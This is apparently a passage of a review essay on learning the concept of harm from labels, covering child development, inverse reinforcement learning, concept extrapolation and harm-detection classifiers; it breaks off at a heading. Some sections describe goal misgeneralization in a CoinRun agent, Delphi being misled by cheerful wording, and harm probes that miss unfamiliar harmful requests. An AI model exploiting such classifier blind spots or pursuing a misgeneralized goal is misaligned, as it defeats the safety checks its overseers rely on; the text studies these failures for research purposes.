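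The kind of knowledge a learner has matters. Murphy and Allopenna (1994), in *The Locus of Knowledge Effects in Concept-Learning*, compared categories with meaningless features, categories with meaningful but unrelated features, and categories whose features are linked by common knowledge. For example, thick insulation, treads and driving on glaciers go together because each helps to explain the others. People learned the linked categories best, but unrelated meaningful features were hardly any easier to learn than meaningless ones. Taking all the features from one subject area did not help either.

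A little prior knowledge can help people learn a category faster. In *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge* (Kaplan and Murphy, 2000), each example had one feature that related to something people already knew and five that they had to learn by rote. People still learned faster than they did without the related feature.

These results support the view that a network of related concepts helps a learner grasp the concept of harm. A child who knows that bodies break and that people need money has some idea of why a fall and a theft might belong in the same category. However, Pazzani measured how quickly students learned, and at least some of his "alpha" students learned the adult-or-stretching rule without any theory to help them. His results agree with Baxter's theorem that related concepts can reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't show that labels alone would be insufficient.

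### One example or three

Children can often work out roughly what a word applies to after hearing it used for one or two things, without anyone telling them what it doesn't apply to. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this by supposing that learners judge each possible meaning by both how plausible it was to begin with and how likely the examples would be if the word had that meaning.

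Let $h$ be a possible meaning and $|h|$ the number of things it covers. If the examples are a random sample of those things, the probability of getting any particular $n$ examples is

$$p(X\mid h)=\frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

as long as $h$ covers all of them, and zero otherwise. The learner multiplies this by the prior probability of $h$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Smaller categories gain on larger ones with every example that fits both.

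Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The neighbourhood has 10 Dalmatians, 50 dogs and 500 animals, and before any example the learner gives "Dalmatian" a probability of 10%, "dog" 80% and "animal" 10%. After one example, the learner divides each probability by the number of animals that meaning covers, which gives 0.1/10 = 0.01 for "Dalmatian", 0.8/50 = 0.016 for "dog" and 0.1/500 = 0.0002 for "animal". After three different Dalmatians, the divisors are 10³, 50³ and 500³.

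| Meaning of "fep" | Before | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10% | 38% | 94% |
| Dog | 80% | 61% | 6% |
| Animal | 10% | 1% | Almost 0% |

All three meanings fit three Dalmatians as well as they fit one, so a learner who only ruled out meanings that didn't fit would learn nothing from the second and third. A Bayesian learner does learn from them, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant "dog".

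Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles, and asked them to pick out everything else that a new word applied to. After one example, the adults chose 76% of the other things of the same everyday kind, such as other breeds when the example was a dog. After three nearly identical examples, they chose 16%. For children aged three and four, who judged toys for a puppet, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The children with one example had heard its label three times, so the drop came from seeing more objects, not from hearing the word more often.

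Later findings conflict on how robust the effect is. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found it only when learners saw all the examples at once, even when there were six, and concluded that it comes from attention, memory and visual comparison. In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) ran 511 online trials, each with a different participant, and found the effect whether people saw the examples together or one after another.

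The $1/|h|^n$ formula also depends on the learner thinking that the teacher drew the examples from the category itself, an assumption that *Still Suspicious* calls "strong sampling". If the speaker simply owned three Dalmatians, it would be no coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank confirmed over five experiments that people generalise more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher picks the examples, although the effect was smaller than Xu and Tenenbaum had reported.

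This kind of learning lets a learner choose between rules that fit all the labels equally well. But if every example of harm is a bodily injury, a learner who assumes the examples are representative will conclude that "harm" probably means bodily injury, and more examples of the same kind will make her surer.

The learner also needs a set of possible meanings to choose from. Xu and Tenenbaum asked the adults how similar the pictured objects were, used the ratings to arrange the objects in a tree of nested groups, and treated each group as a possible meaning. They gave every other set of objects a probability of zero. They point out that a learner without some such inductive bias would never generalise.

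They accept that these prior expectations may be innate or learned, and may draw on words the learner already knows. They also limit their claim to learning which things a word applies to. It may be much harder to learn from a few examples how a concept relates to other concepts, or to a theory of its subject.

### Rules about harm and other rules

A nursery teacher says "Don't do that" to a child who hits another and to a child who leaves the rug during story time, so both acts get the same label. Yet Elliot Turiel (*The Development of Social Knowledge*, 1983) and other psychologists argued that young children distinguish *moral* rules, which typically concern harm, fairness and rights, from *conventional* rules, which keep a group's activities in order.

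*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) lists the questions researchers use to test for the distinction. Researchers describe an act and ask whether it is all right, how bad it is and why. They then ask whether it would be all right if someone in authority allowed it, or if it happened in another place or time. People who draw the distinction tend to say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher permitted it, but that leaving the rug would not.

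Judith Smetana (1981) asked 44 children between the ages of two and a half and nearly five questions of this kind. The children judged moral misdeeds to be more serious and more deserving of punishment than breaches of convention, and were more likely to think them wrong even where no rule forbade them. In later observations of toddlers, Smetana found that adults tend to point out the victim's pain or loss when a child hurts someone, and to give commands or mention rules and disorder when a child breaks a convention. The victim also responds, by crying or hitting back, so children receive much more information than a judgment that the act was wrong.

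Olson argues that a system trained on verdicts alone could get its moral beliefs right only by luck, since reversed verdicts would have taught it the reverse. He proposes training it on correct verdicts and then on reversed ones, after which its views about conventions should change but its views about harm should not. To achieve this, he wants developers to supply basic moral principles, but he takes seriously the objection that these too would hold only because somebody said so. A child is in a different position from either system, because even if a parent praises hitting, the child who is hit still cries. Seeing this protects children only partly from bad teaching, as many societies have brought them up to accept cruelty to slaves or animals.

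The distinction between moral and conventional rules is less clear than the early studies suggested. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many participants, especially poorer ones, treated these as moral wrongs. Conversely, when Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) asked adults about harmful acts from outside the playground, such as whipping a sailor as a punishment, many thought it mattered whether the practice was normal at the time or whether an authority had approved it. So a child may learn early that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says without having a general rule that harm is wrong regardless of authority.

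### Whether children hear enough

Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail have argued that children's moral knowledge goes beyond anything they could have learned from what they hear. Their model is Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar, often called the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*:

1. Children come to make systematic moral distinctions, such as the one between moral and conventional rules.
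2. The commands, praise and blame they receive are too few and too unsystematic to teach these distinctions.
3. So children must have some innate structure that is specific to morality.

Mikhail's main evidence is that most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. Both acts kill one person and save five. Mikhail thinks people judge them differently because they unconsciously follow rules about battery (unwanted bodily contact) and about whether an effect is intended. People usually can't state these rules, and parents are unlikely to teach them.

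Empiricists mostly attack the second premise. Jesse Prinz and others point out that parents enforce rules about harm differently from other rules, as Smetana's observations suggest. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016) argue that even a few examples carry more information than nativists assume. For example, many rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen, and a child could infer this without explicit teaching. Suppose a rule forbade both, and violations of each kind were equally common. The chance that three random violations would all be cases of doing is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Three such examples therefore favour the narrower rule, just as three Dalmatians favour the narrower category.

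Nichols and colleagues gave adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule. When everyone in the examples had actively done something, participants tended to infer that the rule didn't apply to someone who merely let the same thing happen. When the examples included people who let it happen, participants inferred a broader rule. The team also studied recorded speech to young children and found that nearly all of the adults' objections were to things the child had done.

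The experiment shows that adults can infer the scope of a rule from a few cases, but not how they came to consider the two candidate rules. To consider both, a learner must already distinguish acting from allowing, and probably intended results from unintended ones. A nativist can say that these distinctions are the innate structure she had in mind. Nichols can answer that people use them to explain all kinds of behaviour, so they need not be specific to morality. On either view, the learner brings a framework to the labels, as both a prior bias and a set of related concepts. The dispute is about where that framework comes from and whether it is specifically moral.

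Studies of infants have not settled whether people have an innate moral sense. J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) showed babies a puppet-like shape struggling up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it down. All twelve six-month-olds then reached for the helper. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment in a study published in 2024, 49% of several hundred infants chose the helper, about what chance would produce. This result removes some of the most striking evidence for an early moral sense, though an innate structure could also appear later in childhood.

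### Whether feeling is part of what is needed

Children may also learn about harm because other people's suffering upsets them. The psychologist James Blair proposed that signs of distress normally make a person stop an attack, and that a child who repeatedly feels this reaction comes to find the thought of hurting people unpleasant. He argued that this is how children come to see hurting others as wrong in a different way from breaking a convention.

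Blair (1995) tested the idea on psychopaths, who respond unusually weakly to other people's distress. He put the moral and conventional questions to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. Unlike the other patients, the psychopaths did not draw the usual distinction. They were also less likely to say an act was wrong because it hurt someone. Unexpectedly, they treated conventional rules as moral, saying that breaking them would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they might have been trying to show how much they had reformed.

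Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) changed the task so that prisoners could no longer fake good moral judgment by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that people would consider half of the acts on a list wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy scores did.

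The newer study is much larger and deals with the most obvious problem in Blair's. But a prisoner could do well on it by knowing what other people think, even if he saw nothing wrong with the acts himself. Blair's psychopaths did call the harmful acts wrong. Neither study tested whether psychopaths can tell that an act harms someone, so even if Blair was right, his results concern how people judge harm once they have recognised it. At most, they suggest that feeling helps a person to treat harm as a reason in its own right.

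Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer (2006) studied how well twelve people born unable to feel pain could recognize it in others. When painful situations were described in words, the patients' estimates of the pain were much like other people's, and they could also recognize pain in faces. But when they watched video clips of accidents in which the victim's face and voice gave no sign of pain, on average they rated the pain lower than other people did, and their ratings varied more. Among the patients, but not in the comparison group, those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings.

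So a person can learn a good deal about which injuries hurt without ever having felt pain, and having felt it seems to help most when other signs are missing. But the patients had more to learn from than isolated labels, because they grew up among people who cried out, described their pain and explained why they avoided hot stoves. They could also feel fear, grief and sympathy, so the study doesn't show how much someone with no feelings could learn about harm.

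## How value learning supplies what labels leave out

Children learn about harm partly by watching others flinch, apologise and keep knives out of reach. In *value learning*, a machine is meant to use similar evidence, inferring what people value from their choices, judgements or instructions. A machine that could work out what people are trying to avoid might need far fewer labels, or none.

### Inferring values from choices

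The best-known method is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to act so that its total score is high. IRL instead infers from a person's behaviour the reward function she seems to be pursuing.

Suppose a robot watches Maya walk to work. Each morning she can cut across her neighbour's seedbed, crushing some seedlings, or take the longer way round. In a common version of IRL, the robot goes through four steps:

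1. It starts with a model of the situation, which covers the available actions and their results.
2. It considers several possible reward functions. Say that going round scores −1 because of the extra time, while cutting across scores 0 if Maya doesn't care about the seedlings and −3 if she does.
3. It works out how Maya would behave under each reward function. It usually assumes that she is *noisily rational*, which means that she tends to choose the better action but sometimes slips. If the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its reward, Maya would go round on 27% of mornings if she didn't care about the seedlings and on 88% if she did.
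4. It compares these predictions with what she did, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(R\mid\zeta)=\frac{P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}$$

Here $R$ stands for a whole reward function and $\zeta$ for the record of Maya's behaviour. If she goes round the seedlings on nine mornings out of ten, that record is about 7,000 times as likely if she cares about them as if she doesn't. The robot can then apply what it has learned in places where it has never seen her, such as a park with newly planted flowers, even though nobody has told it that crushing plants is bad.

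### The same choices from opposite values

Everything here depends on the assumption in step 3. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without it. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her skills, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. At least three combinations predict exactly the same thing about Maya:

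| Reward for going round | Reward for cutting across | Planner | How often she goes round |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | Tends to choose the higher reward | 88% |
| 1 | 3 | Tends to choose the lower reward | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a habit | 88% |

In the second row, Maya wants to crush the seedlings but nearly always acts against her own wishes. This theory is absurd, but watching her for more mornings would never provide evidence against it. A robot designed to help her that acted on this theory would drive across the seedbed.

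Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in IRL. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Some other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen the person in enough environments, but this one remains even if the observer knows what Maya would do in every possible situation. That includes what she would say, so asking her about the seedlings helps only if the robot assumes that she usually tells the truth.

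The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that produces them. Take any planner $p$ and reward function $R$ that fit Maya's behaviour. Running $p$ on $R$ gives the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into a planner that always produces it. Therefore

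$$K(\text{habit},\,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c$$

where $c$ is a small constant, so the habit theory is never much more complex than the simplest theory that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so the theory that Maya wants the opposite of what she really wants is about as simple as the truth.

They also argue that the true theory is much more complex than the habit theory, because it has to include the strength of each of a person's biases. They offer this part as a conjecture, supported by evidence such as people's disagreements about what is rational. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the true theory in a single symbol. Goodman's riddle raised the same difficulty about which words count as basic.

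Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone could not have supplied these assumptions. Noisy rationality is one of them, and it rules out the second and third rows of the table. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a model that assumes noisy rationality infers preferences they don't have. Some researchers therefore build specific biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

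An observer who could look inside a person's head would have more evidence of what that person wants. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. She wants the money if she calls because her cards are strong, and wants Bob to have it if she calls because his confident manner convinces her that he will win. Her decision procedure would show which motive she has, but only to someone who already knew which parts of it represented her cards and Bob's manner.

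Labels are ambiguous in the same way, because labelling is also behaviour. Suppose annotators mark thefts from rich people as "not harm". They may have a concept of harm that excludes such thefts, or they may have the usual concept and a prejudice against the rich. A system can tell which is true only if it assumes something about how annotators go wrong. The framework that IRL needs is therefore a set of prior assumptions about people, which the developer has to supply.

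### The concepts behind a choice

A person's choices also depend on how she understands her situation. Someone who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is may look as if she wants a bicycle to hit her. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and argues that a system can't reliably infer people's values until it takes their concepts into account.

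Let $T$ be the true rules of the situation, which give the probability of each result of each action. The person plans with a simpler version, $\tilde T$, which the team calls her *construal*. Standard IRL assumes that she plans with $T$. Rane and colleagues propose inferring her construal and her reward function together, again by Bayes' rule ($\propto$ means "is proportional to"):

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R,\tilde T)\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)$$

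They also give an upper limit on how much ignoring the construal can cost. Let $v$ and $\tilde v$ be the total rewards that a system would earn in the real situation with and without the assumption that the person planned with $T$. Then

$$|v-\tilde v|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count, $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty, and the last factor measures the greatest mismatch between $T$ and $\tilde T$ for any action $a$ in any state $s$. The team calls this bound tight, but it tells us little when the mismatch is large. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $|R|_{\max}$ is 1 and the person is completely wrong about a single action, the limit is 180, although no two totals could differ by more than 20. It shows that the loss could be serious without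 showing that it usually is.

In their simulation, walkers cross a grid towards a pink goal or a yellow one. Large blocks stand in the way, but some have pale notches that walkers can pass through. One walker prefers pink but doesn't realise that the notches are passable. In two of the three grids, blocks surround the pink goal, so she settles for yellow. Standard IRL confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

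The team then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether she knew about the notches. In the hard case, 70% identified the preferred goal correctly, and in the other three cases 98% or 99% did. People's judgements of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with standard IRL's, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, and that every walker would choose her favourite colour if she thought she could reach it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can reason about someone else's concepts, but weaker evidence that they do so without a hint.

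Joint inference is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and it adds another unknown. It works in the grids because the researchers allowed only two construals and assumed noisy rationality. Rane and colleagues accept that a hard-coded list of construals would be inadequate in the real world. The developer has to supply both an assumption about how people plan and a network of concepts that people might be using.

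Their proposal matters for labels because a label doesn't record what the annotator knew. Someone who has never heard that two medicines interact dangerously may mark advice to combine them as "not harmful". A system that takes her label at face value learns that the advice is safe, but one that models her ignorance could infer that she would condemn the advice if she knew about the interaction. Sometimes the machine lacks a concept that people have. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues blame the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber on the car's lack of any concept of jaywalking.

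### Learning with human-like similarities

How a learner applies a label to new cases depends on which cases it treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner learns human values more easily when it judges similarity as people do.

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Groups of 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, such as morality, compassion or fairness. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were in each of the 1,225 possible pairs. A simple learning program then took 1,000 turns. On each turn, it chose an action from a random selection and received a score close to people's average rating. During learning, it could choose from only 25 of the actions, and the researchers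 tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

The program could not change its measure of similarity, which the researchers took from one of 20 language models. The correlation between a model's similarities and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Programs whose similarities were closer to people's generally chose better among the new actions. Across the models, agreement with people correlated at 0.63 with the average morality of the chosen actions, 0.53 with their compassion, 0.41 with their honesty and 0.35 with their fairness. Closer agreement failed to help only for difficulty. With just 20 models, the weaker correlations could be due to chance. The reported p-values are very low, but they must count repeated runs of the same model as separate data.

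The effect was clearer in a control experiment with two programs that both learned from ratings of morality. One used people's own similarity ratings to compare actions, while the other treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. Over 1,000 turns with the new actions, the first made about 18 immoral choices and the second about 438.

The team also tested nine chat models by listing past actions and scores in a prompt. In this test, agreement with people's similarity judgments had a correlation of only 0.1 with the average score. The models were already extensively trained on human preferences and hardly ever chose an immoral action, so there was little room for improvement. Harm was not among the ten qualities, so the experiment provides no evidence about it in particular. All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States.

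Wynn and colleagues thus supply a framework, in the sense of a prior bias, and they get it from people who already have a network of related concepts. Collecting people's similarity ratings on a large scale would be expensive, since 5,000 actions make about 12.5 million pairs. In practice, a system would have to learn similarity mostly from pretraining.

### Keeping several readings of the labels

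Another approach is to treat the labels as ambiguous and detect when the ambiguity matters. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on Occam's razor, calls this *concept extrapolation*, and his standard example is a video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end of the level.

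The training rewards fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", and the system had in effect settled on one of them. Under concept extrapolation, it would look for several goals that fit the training rewards equally well, then compare them on new levels for which it had no rewards. There it would find that the two goals require different moves. It could then ask a person which goal was meant, or look for a route that satisfied both.

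The method would keep the welfare, injury and pain rules when applied to the six labelled events discussed earlier. If the system then encountered a theft that the victim never notices, it would detect that the rules disagree and request a verdict. This resembles active learning, except that the questions come from situations the system encounters.

Concept extrapolation makes good use of labels, but it still needs a prior bias to decide which of the rules that fit them to keep. A system that kept every such rule would have to refer every new case to a person. If it keeps only a few, the right one may be missing, and the system will not refer a case on which all its rules make the same mistake. The developer supplies the bias, and someone has to be available to judge the cases it refers.

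In later writing on what he calls value generalisation, Armstrong says people handle an unfamiliar situation in three steps. They notice that it doesn't fit their experience, work out which features matter, and weigh the relevant concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at weighing concepts but too dependent on the description they receive. In an old story, Plato defines a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told a recent Claude model the story with the chicken described as a small, pale and stupid fellow. The model firmly classified the fellow as human and never mentioned that he might be a chicken.

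Critics replied that this was unfair, since Plato's audience could see the bird and the model had only a few misleading words. A model with a camera might have done better. Armstrong answers that describing unfamiliar situations correctly is an unsolved problem, and that more training data only fixes the failures people already know about. His answer doesn't settle how many failures will remain as models improve, and he admits that both sides can read the same evidence as support.

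A more serious objection is that when a system gives a verdict on something no human has faced, no label exists to show whether it is right. Armstrong says a good theory of generalisation would let developers test, and to some extent prove, that a system extends human values at least as well as a person would. He has kept the details of his plan private, so nobody else can assess whether it would work. He also concedes that a method for generalising values would probably make AI systems more capable in other ways, which could be dangerous.

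### Whether a capable learner would find human concepts unaided

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has suggested that a learner may acquire much of the framework without being taught it. In his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, he proposes that for most systems, a short summary captures what matters at a distance. For example, a litre of gas contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but nearly everything about them that affects distant objects comes down to a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. He thinks that everyday human concepts, such as "tree", correspond to these summaries, and that many different kinds of learner will arrive at the same ones because they are what is worth remembering.

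If harm is a natural abstraction, a model trained to predict text would represent it before being trained on any labels, and a few labels would be enough to pick out that representation. There is some reason to expect this, because knowing whether someone has been harmed helps to predict text about what she does next, such as whether she complains, sues, sees a doctor or avoids the person responsible.

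But injury, financial loss, wrongdoing and "what people call harm" are also useful for prediction, perhaps more useful than harm itself. Labelled examples would have to show which of these concepts is meant, and they can never rule out the last, because the labels record what people call harm. Harm also differs from temperature in that it may depend on what would otherwise have happened, or on what someone was entitled to expect. Two societies with different tipping customs could disagree about what counts as harm without either being wrong about the physical world. A model may also have the concept of harm without using it to decide what to do.

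Minyoung Huh and colleagues make a related claim, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, it holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on one that reflects the statistical structure of the world, even when the models differ in design or one learns from images and another from text. Huh's team tested whether different models place the same data points close together. Jha and colleagues, cited in *Representing Beauty* (2025), translated between the representations of different models without matched pairs of examples to learn from.

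Later results are more mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) discusses a rival "Aristotelian" hypothesis, based on a finding that models agree on which items are close neighbours but that evidence for convergence on a large scale is weaker. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. The models are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. On a standard measure of similarity, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so a high score can come from a shared design without any learning about the world.

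Even strong convergence would not show that the world determines the concepts. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists three other proposed causes: training may favour simple representations, larger models may have more possible representations in common, and few representations may work for many tasks at once. The third is close to Baxter's idea of learning related tasks together.

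None of these tests compares a model's concept of harm with a person's. The closest evidence comes from Wynn and colleagues. The most human-like model they tested, GPT-4, had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's judgements of which actions are similar. That is low for a model that is supposed to have learned our concepts without help. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers asked it how "related" two actions were but asked people how "similar" they were.

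Wentworth thinks a learner does need a framework, consisting of a prior bias and a network of concepts. But nobody has to write it down, because the learner acquires it from the structure of the world and a large amount of unlabelled data.

### Learning from people who give false verdicts

All these methods rely on people whose choices or verdicts are roughly sound. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, study what happens when they aren't. Their program learns norms from testimony, such as that smoking indoors is not allowed. It treats each statement as evidence and adopts a norm once the combined evidence is strong enough. Learning of this kind is purely *bottom-up*, so a program given only testimony that hitting people is good will adopt that norm.

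The researchers therefore add five moral axioms that testimony can't override. Four forbid harming an agent, being unfair, hindering someone's freedom and hindering access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. The program applies them using rules of *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. The most important rule is that if a kind of act is forbidden, every more specific kind is forbidden too. The program's knowledge base records that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one, so kicking a dog is forbidden, however often someone tells the program otherwise.

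To test this, Olson and Forbus collected acts from psychological studies of moral and conventional rules and reversed every verdict. In this "Inverted World", hitting people and eating with one's fingers are both obligatory. They trained one version of the program with the axioms and one without.

| Judgement tested | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acts judged correctly despite false testimony | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
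| Reversed conventions accepted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The score of zero was inevitable because that version's only evidence was false verdicts. The axioms hardly interfered with learning conventions, which is a more informative result. The only exception was talking back to a teacher, which the knowledge base linked to harm.

The axioms protected all 27 norms that rested on prohibitions but only one of the seven that rested on the obligation to help. This is because a ban on harming people rules out every way of harming them, but a duty to help doesn't require every way of helping, so the program can't derive a duty to share from a duty to help.

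Olson and Forbus supply two kinds of framework, stated principles and a network of related concepts, and people have to write both by hand. The researchers added concepts missing from the knowledge base. Where the psychological studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, they chose the label that fitted their axioms. Both versions of the program judged every act correctly when trained on the true verdicts, but the researchers tested them on the same acts they had used for training.

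Their program already had the information that kicking is a kind of harming, so it was not learning what harm is. The false testimony was only about whether acts were allowed. An adversary who could get the program to accept that kicking doesn't hurt dogs might bypass the axiom without challenging it.

The accuracy of a program's concept of harm also affects what the axioms imply. Olson and Forbus point out that a surgeon's duty to cure a patient can imply a duty to cut her, which contradicts the ban on harm. They welcome such contradictions as a way of detecting moral dilemmas. But on the counterfactual comparative account, an operation that saves the patient's life does her no harm overall, so a program with that concept of harm would detect no dilemma.

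## Harm detectors trained on labelled cases

Olson and Forbus protected their program from false verdicts by writing moral axioms into it. Most researchers who have trained systems to judge right and wrong or to detect harm have supplied only cases and verdicts. Any framework such a system has is a prior bias or a set of related concepts, which it gets from pretraining or from how someone chose to describe the cases.

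### From Guarini's networks to Delphi

In an early experiment, described in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people could learn to make moral judgements without principles. He trained small neural networks to label cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. Each case listed who did what to whom, the motive and a consequence. The networks then classified most new cases of the same kind correctly. But Guarini had chosen the features used to describe every case, so the networks did not have to identify motive as a relevant feature. He also concluded that principles best explain how people change their minds about a case.

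In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 labelled examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality, and used it to fine-tune pretrained language models. On everyday morality, their best model got about 90% of the ordinary test cases right. It scored about 63% on a harder test, from which the team had filtered out cases that were easy for models. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

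In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, built Delphi by fine-tuning a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements, some of them from ETHICS. People agreed with about 92% of its verdicts on new situations. Delphi took some account of context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong. But users soon found that cheerful wording could mislead it. For example, it approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy".

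General-purpose language models now answer moral questions without a separate system like Delphi. Developers use labelled cases mainly for the narrower task of training detectors to flag harmful requests to AI systems. Some of these detectors are also given a written policy. Probes are trained only on the labels, so they are a better test of what labels can teach, although their inputs are a pretrained model's internal activations.

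### Probes that fail on unfamiliar requests

Wang and colleagues, whose probes did badly on unfamiliar requests, used seven chat models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. A language model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe received the last layer's activations for the last token. It was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a boundary as far as possible from both.

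The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The team then tested each probe on three collections not used in its training. Dolly contains harmless requests, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful training requests | Familiar requests | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
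|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in every column. The probes did well on Dolly and very poorly on the other two because they classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless, regardless of content. Five of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 2.5% or less of HarmBench.

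Technical choices don't seem to explain the low accuracy on AdvBench. It stayed between 23% and 46% when the team tried the first, middle and last layers of three models, and base models gave about the same results as chat models. Classifiers that only count words did nearly as well on familiar requests, so that test was easy to pass without any grasp of harm.

After the bomb-and-bread experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites, most of which the probes had flagged, to change the sentence patterns but keep the content harmless. Accuracy recovered from 21–37% to 83–100%. They conclude that the probes had been responding to the patterns.

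This conclusion is probably right, but the paraphrases are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The correct answer for every paraphrase was "harmless", so a probe that called everything unfamiliar harmless would also have regained its accuracy. A stronger test would paraphrase the original harmful requests in the same way and check whether the probes still caught them. Some of the rewrites may also have been strange rather than plainly innocent, because the team told GPT-4o to look for innocent words that resemble the harmful ones and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

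The probes also relied on individual words. XSTest, a test set by Paul Röttger and colleagues, includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

Yet the models that supplied the activations could do the task when asked directly. Three of them, told to answer "Yes" if a prompt was harmful and "No" if it was safe, classified between 96.5% and 100% of each collection correctly. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But the researchers asked the models only about Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where alarming words and harmful requests mostly occur together, so the models' answers to XSTest and to the bread requests would have been more informative.

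### Whether the labels also fitted "is a question"

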